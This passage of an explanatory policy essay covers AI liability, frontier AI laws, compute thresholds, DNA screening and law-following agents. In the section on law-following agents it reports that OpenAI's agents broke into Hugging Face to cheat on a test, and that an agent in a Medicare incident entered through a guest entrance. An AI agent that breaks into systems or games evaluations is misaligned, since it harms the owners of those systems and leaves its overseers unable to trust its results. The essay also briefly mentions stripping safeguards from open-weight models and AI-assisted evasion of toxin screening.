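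Ball does not offer these contracts as a solution to catastrophes, and thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to prevent them, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. The same problem applies to punitive damages. It applies less to compulsory insurance, because a manager cannot ignore a premium due this year.

Ball also suggests a safe harbour to protect companies that follow recognised safety practices. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, takes a similar approach to the largest harms. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would limit a developer's liability if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The bill covers harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The Future of Life Institute's bill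 has almost the same thresholds but would make the developer strictly liable for such harms.

This kind of protection eases Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure, because a company has less reason to hide a danger if nobody can sue over an honest report. But a developer could publish a report and still release a dangerous model. People harmed by the model would then have to prove recklessness, which is harder than proving negligence under existing law.

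### When attackers and defenders buy the same model

All of these proposals assume that making AI companies pay for harm will reduce it. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making them pay may increase harm and still leave society better off, using a model described in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026).

In Gans's model, AI providers sell the same service at the same price to productive users, attackers, and defenders who protect the attackers' targets. Liability raises the providers' costs and so can raise the price. Suppose an attacker and a hospital each run ten agents, and a higher price makes each cut back to five. The attacker is just as likely to get in, but the two sides use half as much computing power. Gans finds that a higher common price saves resources in this way without changing the attacker's success or profit, as long as the target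 is defending itself.

Compensation increases harm because a hospital that expects the AI company to pay for a break-in has less reason to defend itself, so more attacks succeed and attackers earn more. If the savings are worth more than the extra harm, society gains overall. A higher price also drives away some productive users, so the best level of liability has to balance all of these effects. Gans finds that, for a monopoly with access to cybersecurity uses held fixed, partial liability can be best but full liability never is, provided the service is worth offering at all.

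The model also includes safeguards that block attackers without hindering productive users. When competition is strong, society does best if every provider has these safeguards, but each provider is tempted to remove its own unless liability is high enough. If the law required every provider to have them, liability would add nothing. The temptation to remove safeguards supports the earlier worry that each developer will point to the others' unprotected models, and suggests that holding one company liable does little unless its competitors are liable too.

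These theoretical results depend on attackers and defenders paying the same price, an assumption that open-weight models weaken. If liability made closed models more expensive, hospitals that relied on them would cut back, while attackers who downloaded a free model from abroad would not, shifting the balance towards the attackers. The results also assume that money can compensate for harm, which is more plausible for a company's lost income than for a patient's death.

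### Developers abroad and users nobody can find

Now suppose the man who attacked the hospital used an open-weight model from a Chinese company, ran it on his own computer, and was never caught.

| Who pays | If the developer is abroad | If nobody can trace the user |
|---|---|---|
| Host and user | An American host pays, if there was one | The host pays, but a model run at home has no host |
| Frontier developers, for catastrophes | The developer is liable, but the victim may be unable to collect | The developer is still liable if the harm was foreseeable |
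| Developer, when an agent goes wrong | The developer is liable, but the victim may be unable to collect | The victim may be unable to prove that the user was innocent |
| Company responsible for a near miss | The victim may be unable to collect | The victim needs another defendant to sue |
| Insurer | The developer may never have bought insurance | The insurer pays only if the developer is liable |
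| No-fault fund | The fund pays | The fund pays |

An American court can order a foreign company to pay if the company has enough connection to the United States, and can seize any property it has there. A company that sells services to Americans therefore has something to lose, but one that only publishes its model's weights may have no property there. If that company is Chinese, the victim would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Weil suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's tort judgments, but doubts that it is practical.

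The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after they release a model's weights. That would give an American company a strong reason to test a model before publishing it. A foreign company with no American property could ignore the rule, and Americans could still download its model. The bill might therefore reduce the number of dangerous American open-weight models without much reducing the number of people who have a dangerous model.

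Weil argues that open release can also speed up competition in ways that no lawsuit could address. If Meta published a model and terrorists altered it and used it to make a biological weapon, their victims could plausibly sue Meta. But if Chinese companies learned from the model and caught up, an American competitor might hurry and release something dangerous. Meta would have contributed to that harm too, but no court would find the connection close enough to hold it liable. Weil concludes that open-weight models may need some direct regulation.

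Only the no-fault fund can pay the hospital without anyone being found at fault. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls such a fund the "net", alongside the "stick" of liability and the "carrot" of immunity for companies that accept outside audits. Since the 1980s, the United States has compensated people injured by vaccines through a no-fault fund, financed by a small tax on each dose. A charge on developers and cloud companies could finance a similar fund for AI.

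A flat charge would give companies no reason to be careful, because a safe developer would pay as much as a reckless one. If the charge depended on risk, officials would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened, as juries and insurers would under Weil's proposal. American companies would also pay for harm done with foreign models whose developers contributed nothing to the fund. If the fund paid every loss in full, a hospital would have less reason to replace its old computers, so the fund might have to pay only part of the loss or require basic security first.

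## Proposals to act before harm occurs

A fund can compensate a hospital for lost records, but it cannot end an epidemic or retrieve a model's weights from everyone who downloaded them. To prevent such harms, a legislature has to decide in advance whom to regulate. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI supply chain into seven stages, and the number of parties a rule must reach varies enormously from stage to stage. The counts below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

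| Stage | Example of a rule | Parties to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and manufacturers | License exports of advanced chips | A handful |
| Cloud providers | Check who rents large amounts of computing power | Dozens |
| Data suppliers | Keep dangerous biological data out of training sets | Thousands |
| Model developers | Test models before release | About five at the frontier, dozens behind it |
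| Application deployers | Watch for misuse by customers | Many thousands |
| Enabling platforms, such as sites that host models | Remove models built for crime | Dozens |
| End users | Punish harmful uses | Hundreds of millions |

Rules for chip makers need few inspectors, but Curl and Rozenshtein warn that interventions early in the supply chain are blunt. A chip manufacturer cannot know whether a customer will use its chips to design vaccines or to attack hospitals. A rule for users can forbid exactly the harmful act, but the police have to find one offender among hundreds of millions of people. Most recent legislation targets frontier developers, who can test what their models do. There are only about five of them, according to the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

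### Rules for the few who build frontier models

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each frontier model when they release it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

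New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither law limits how dangerous a model may be. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can punish it for violating that framework but not for setting weak standards in it.

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some disasters. Several states then shifted their attention from liability to transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the United States and abroad, that companies should be required to publish safety frameworks. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups object that transparency is not enough without binding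 government standards and mandatory independent audits.

The state laws also define catastrophe in a way that fits a single terrible event better than smaller harms caused by many capable actors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under both laws the deaths, injuries or property damage must arise from a "single incident". California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If 10,000 novices each used the same model to do $200,000 of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left out the single-incident requirement.

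The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold than California's SB 53 and gives regulators stronger powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which California cannot do under SB 53.

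Small firms that adapt other companies' models mostly escape these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than that. A draft statute by Ball would instead treat anyone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further) as the developer of the new version. That definition covers a firm that sells unguarded models to fraudsters, but also thousands of students and hobbyists, so the duties would have to be light.

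### What a training-compute threshold assumes

Officials cannot easily measure how dangerous a model is before someone has tested it, but a developer knows roughly how much computation it is about to use. A company can therefore tell in advance whether a law with a computation threshold applies to it. The threshold also exempts small developers. If a chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, ten thousand such chips would need almost four months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would cost about $56 million at $2 an hour for each chip.

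The threshold is based on the assumption that only models that are very expensive to train can be dangerous. Legislators who worry that doing harm will no longer require much skill have therefore written laws that depend on another practical barrier, the cost of training. That cost is falling too, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation.

In a 2024 paper on language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other researchers, combined results from many tests and estimated a faster rate of improvement, though one broadly in line with earlier work. The table shows how long it would take before a developer could match a model without crossing California's threshold. One column uses the eight-month estimate,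 and the other assumes the computation needed falls sixfold each year, to show the effect of a faster rate.

| Computation used for the first model | Halving every 8 months | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 27 months | 15 months |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 53 months | 31 months |

The first model remains subject to the law, but a later model with the same abilities may fall below the law's threshold. A threshold therefore protects longest against abilities that first appear in models far above it, and gives very little protection against those that first appear just above it. Copying shortens this protection further, because a company that trains on a stronger model's answers does not have to repeat all the computation that produced that model.

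Progress may be slower for developers with little money. A second paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), found that much of the measured gain in efficiency appears only at large scale, and that small models have improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If so, the table overstates how quickly a small group could reach a given ability while staying outside the law. But even if the cost of that ability falls slowly, it will eventually drop below a fixed legal threshold.

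Lawmakers can lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, but the law would then cover many harmless models. They can also let officials add individual models. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a systemic risk if its abilities justify it, and can change the threshold without new legislation. California asks a state agency to review its definitions every year, but the agency can only recommend changes to the legislature.

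### Federal law and three proposals

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement, but Conner calls the system that developed around it licensing in practice, and includes in that system the month's export-control order against Anthropic. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A president can act this quickly without a legislature's agreement, but a later president can abandon the policy just as quickly.

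Members of Congress have proposed three main alternatives. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive proposal. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July 2026, which placed heavier duties on larger developers. It contained the core of the frontier oversight rules in the draft Great American AI Act, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that it followed that draft by only seven weeks. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have displaced new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act draft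 the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act, outlined in November, makes federal law a minimum that states may exceed. It still sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations to do the testing.

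Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also limit how quickly a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI development. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

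Any power to block a release depends on having people who can judge the model. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a similar blueprint, says that such a power is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be a faster and more independent option than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. That supports the SAFE approach, provided that Congress pays for enough evaluators and the government can compete with AI companies to hire them.

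Passage is far from certain. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their Senate majority at 56–44, short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster.

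States may act first. A report commissioned by California's governor recommended in November that the state have authority to cap how fast AI improves itself and to order emergency shutdowns. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature starting in January.

### Eighteen months

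Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, the safety standards would begin in July 2028.

In recent tests of hacking ability, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four to seven months. A dangerous ability that first appeared in a closed model on the day of enactment could therefore be downloadable by the summer of 2027, about a year before the standards applied. Attacks would also become cheaper. At the rates of price decline measured for other tasks by Roodman and Bye and by Gundlach and colleagues, an attack that cost $1,000 at enactment would cost between $20 and $90 after 18 months.

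The draft partly covers the gap by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately. An emergency order could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model's weights, which may be the most valuable thing the government could do in that period. But officials would have to recognise the danger before the release, perhaps without the evaluators the rest of the act is supposed to provide. They also could not stop a release in China.

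Some delay is justified because an agency has to hire staff, write standards and consider public comments, and a rushed standard might require the wrong tests for years. Other duties need less preparation. A company needs no official testing method to publish its own plans or report an accident, so companies had to comply with California's SB 53 about three months after the governor signed it in late September 2025. Congress could likewise start incident reporting at once and allow more time for the standards that an agency must write.

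### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would go further than the state laws. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

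David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Critics had some grounds for suspicion, because in October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law.

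The November plan is harder to explain as self-interest, because waiting periods most disadvantage the leading companies, and Anthropic is one of them. But approval and testing can also protect established companies from new competitors, because large firms can comply more easily, as Dickinson observed of privacy law. Legislators can address this by exempting small companies, as California's revenue test largely does. However, a small company with a dangerous model would then escape the strictest duties, so the exemption is safe only if dangerous models remain expensive to build. Whether outside testing would work does not depend on Anthropic's motives. Lawmakers can adopt that part of the plan and have someone with no stake in the outcome write the details.

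The waiting period is mainly meant to address a different danger, that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can supervise them. Its effect on the spread of dangerous abilities would depend on how the companies trailing the leaders make progress. If they mostly copy the leading models, delaying those models by 90 days would slow everyone. If they progress independently, open-weight models would reach a given ability on the same date as before, and defenders would lose up to 90 days of their head start.

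### Screening what attackers still need

Some measures do not depend on controlling AI. A person who learns from a model how to build a virus must still obtain its genetic material, usually by ordering synthetic DNA from one of the dozens of companies that sell it. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for a suspicious purchase. This screening protects people whether the attacker used a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

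Many suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily, but the checks have large gaps. In an exercise reported in 2024, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, disguised with simple methods that a determined attacker might also have used. Thirty-six of 38 suppliers shipped them. An American framework published that year required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened, but private buyers could still use suppliers that did not.

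AI can also help people evade screening. Wittmann and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2025 that protein-design software could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening tools missed many of them. The makers of the screening tools then improved them, and the new versions caught on average about 97 per cent of the rewritten sequences most likely to work, but an attacker needs only one working sequence to get through.

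A legal duty to screen DNA orders would hold careless suppliers to the same standard as careful ones. Regulators would also need to detect orders split among several companies, none of which sees enough of the sequence to recognise it. They would have to cover machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, since each machine sold effectively adds a supplier. Screening makes an attack harder again, much as Surden recommends, and places only a modest burden on ordinary biology. Hacking has no similar check because an attacker needs no rare material.

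### Giving defenders a head start

To protect against hacking, governments and developers can let defenders use a powerful model before everyone else. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish weakening the attackers, which they call defanging the wolves, from strengthening the targets, which they call armouring the sheep. Early access strengthens the targets. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, for instance, let a few organisations look for flaws in important software first.

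The head start is useful only if repairs reach the people at risk. To protect hospitals that are slow to install repairs, a government would have to pay for new equipment and technicians as well as arrange access for software companies. The 30 days in the June order are for the government to examine a model, so they would be especially short for getting repairs to hospitals.

Somebody must also choose who gets early access, and developers now make that choice largely by themselves. Each additional recipient adds to the risk of a leak, but a short list leaves out most of the people who need protection and gives those on it a commercial advantage. A statute could require developers to include hospitals, utilities and the volunteers who maintain widely used free software.

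### Agents designed to obey the law

Prison cannot deter an AI agent, but its developer can train it to refuse to break the law. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in a 2025 law review article and called it *law-following AI*. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They also use the term for a policy of legally requiring such agents in some settings.

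*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) explains why obedience to the user is not enough. An agent that always did what its user wanted would help the man who wanted to destroy the hospital's records. A developer could give the agent moral values that no user can override, but people disagree about morality and no authority can settle their disputes. Laws have democratic backing, come from a limited set of written sources, and are usually more precise than moral values. Courts can also settle disagreements about what a law means.

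Designing agents to refuse illegal means could have prevented the breaches of summer 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. If the design had worked, they would have accepted a worse result instead. Under negligence law, a court would consider only after the break-in whether OpenAI had taken enough care.

It is uncertain whether building AI agents to follow the law would work. Developers do not yet know how to make agents follow their users' intentions reliably, and making them follow the law may be no easier. Lawyers disagree about some cases. In the Medicare incident, it was unclear whether an agent that used a guest entrance had accessed restricted data at all. An agent could ask a person whenever the law was unclear, but a business would soon abandon an agent that stopped every few minutes. Workshop participants also discussed the danger of "perfect enforcement".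 People sometimes break trivial or outdated laws without anyone minding, and some unjust laws changed because people disobeyed them.

A more basic objection is that people can alter open-weight models. If a developer trained a model to obey the law and published its weights, the man who attacked the hospital could train that behavior out of his copy, just as people already remove other safeguards. A law requiring obedient agents would bind the companies that sell them and the customers who leave them unaltered, but it would not stop someone already willing to commit a serious crime. Banks and other businesses could refuse to deal with agents that lacked proof of a lawful design. This would hamper an agent trying to open a fraudulent account, but not one breaking into a network. The proposal therefore does more to reduce accidents, and crimes by people who use hosted services, than to offset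 the growing number of attackers who can run their own models.

### Whether statutes should name technologies or harms

A technology-neutral rule names a harm or an act rather than the technology used. The law against murder works this way, and it has needed no amendment for new weapons. A rule that names a technology may stop fitting when the technology changes. The Montana court faced this problem when it had to decide whether a car was a wagon.

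Neutral wording suits rules on punishment and compensation, because a court applies them after it knows what harm occurred and who might have caused it. Preventive rules are harder to write this way. If a statute required everyone to take precautions against catastrophic cyberattacks, a particular company still wouldn't know whether it had to hire an auditor next month. Someone has to identify the companies beforehand, and for now the amount of computation used is one of the few things a regulator can check.

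SB 53 combines the two methods. It identifies models by computation and revenue, but defines catastrophe mainly by deaths and damage. That definition should last much longer than the criteria for identifying models. DNA screening is even more technology-neutral, since a supplier looks for dangerous sequences and need not ask whether AI designed them.

Legislators can also put the purpose in the statute and leave the measurements to an agency. Congress might tell CAISI to cover any model that gives an untrained person substantial help with a mass-casualty attack, and let it choose and update the tests. Congress would have to grant that power clearly. In 2024 the Supreme Court told federal judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a regulator that stretched old wording to fit a new kind of model could easily lose in court.

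Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" will fail. He prefers a competitive market of verifiers whom the government holds accountable for results. Verifiers could change their tests much faster than Congress could amend a statute. But a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier may look for a lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could assign verifiers to developers instead, but this would remove some of the competition that Freedman wants.

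### The fear of concentrated power

Rules are easiest to enforce at a chokepoint, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that spreading AI among more companies can make enforcement harder. A government that wants easy enforcement therefore has a reason to prefer five large companies to five hundred small ones. The large companies and the officials then gain influence over each other, because the officials depend on the companies for information and the companies cannot operate without permission.

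The controls on advanced chips show that having few parties does not guarantee strict enforcement. Lau and colleagues recount that after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia had enough at stake to lobby persistently, and a single department could grant what it wanted. A *New York Times* investigation later found that some of the approved firms had ties to suppliers of China's military. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

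The opposite danger is that officials use a chokepoint to harm a company they dislike or to favour another. A licensing law could limit both dangers with safeguards like those the Supreme Court required of film censors. The June order against Anthropic lacked such safeguards. If a statute like the MONITOR Act included them, it could protect developers better than the present informal system does, even though it would openly require approval.

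Law-following agents could provide a further check if governments use AI for work that officials now do. A leader who wants to break the law has needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. Agents that followed every order would remove that obstacle. According to the workshop proceedings, immunity from lawsuits and the prospect of pardons already make punishment a weak restraint on governments, and few participants disputed that punishment would restrain governmental AI agents even less than human officials. An agent built to refuse unlawful orders would preserve some of the resistance a leader now meets. But the government would be supplying these agents to itself, so a court or legislature would need the power to inspect them and a way to know when someone had changed them.
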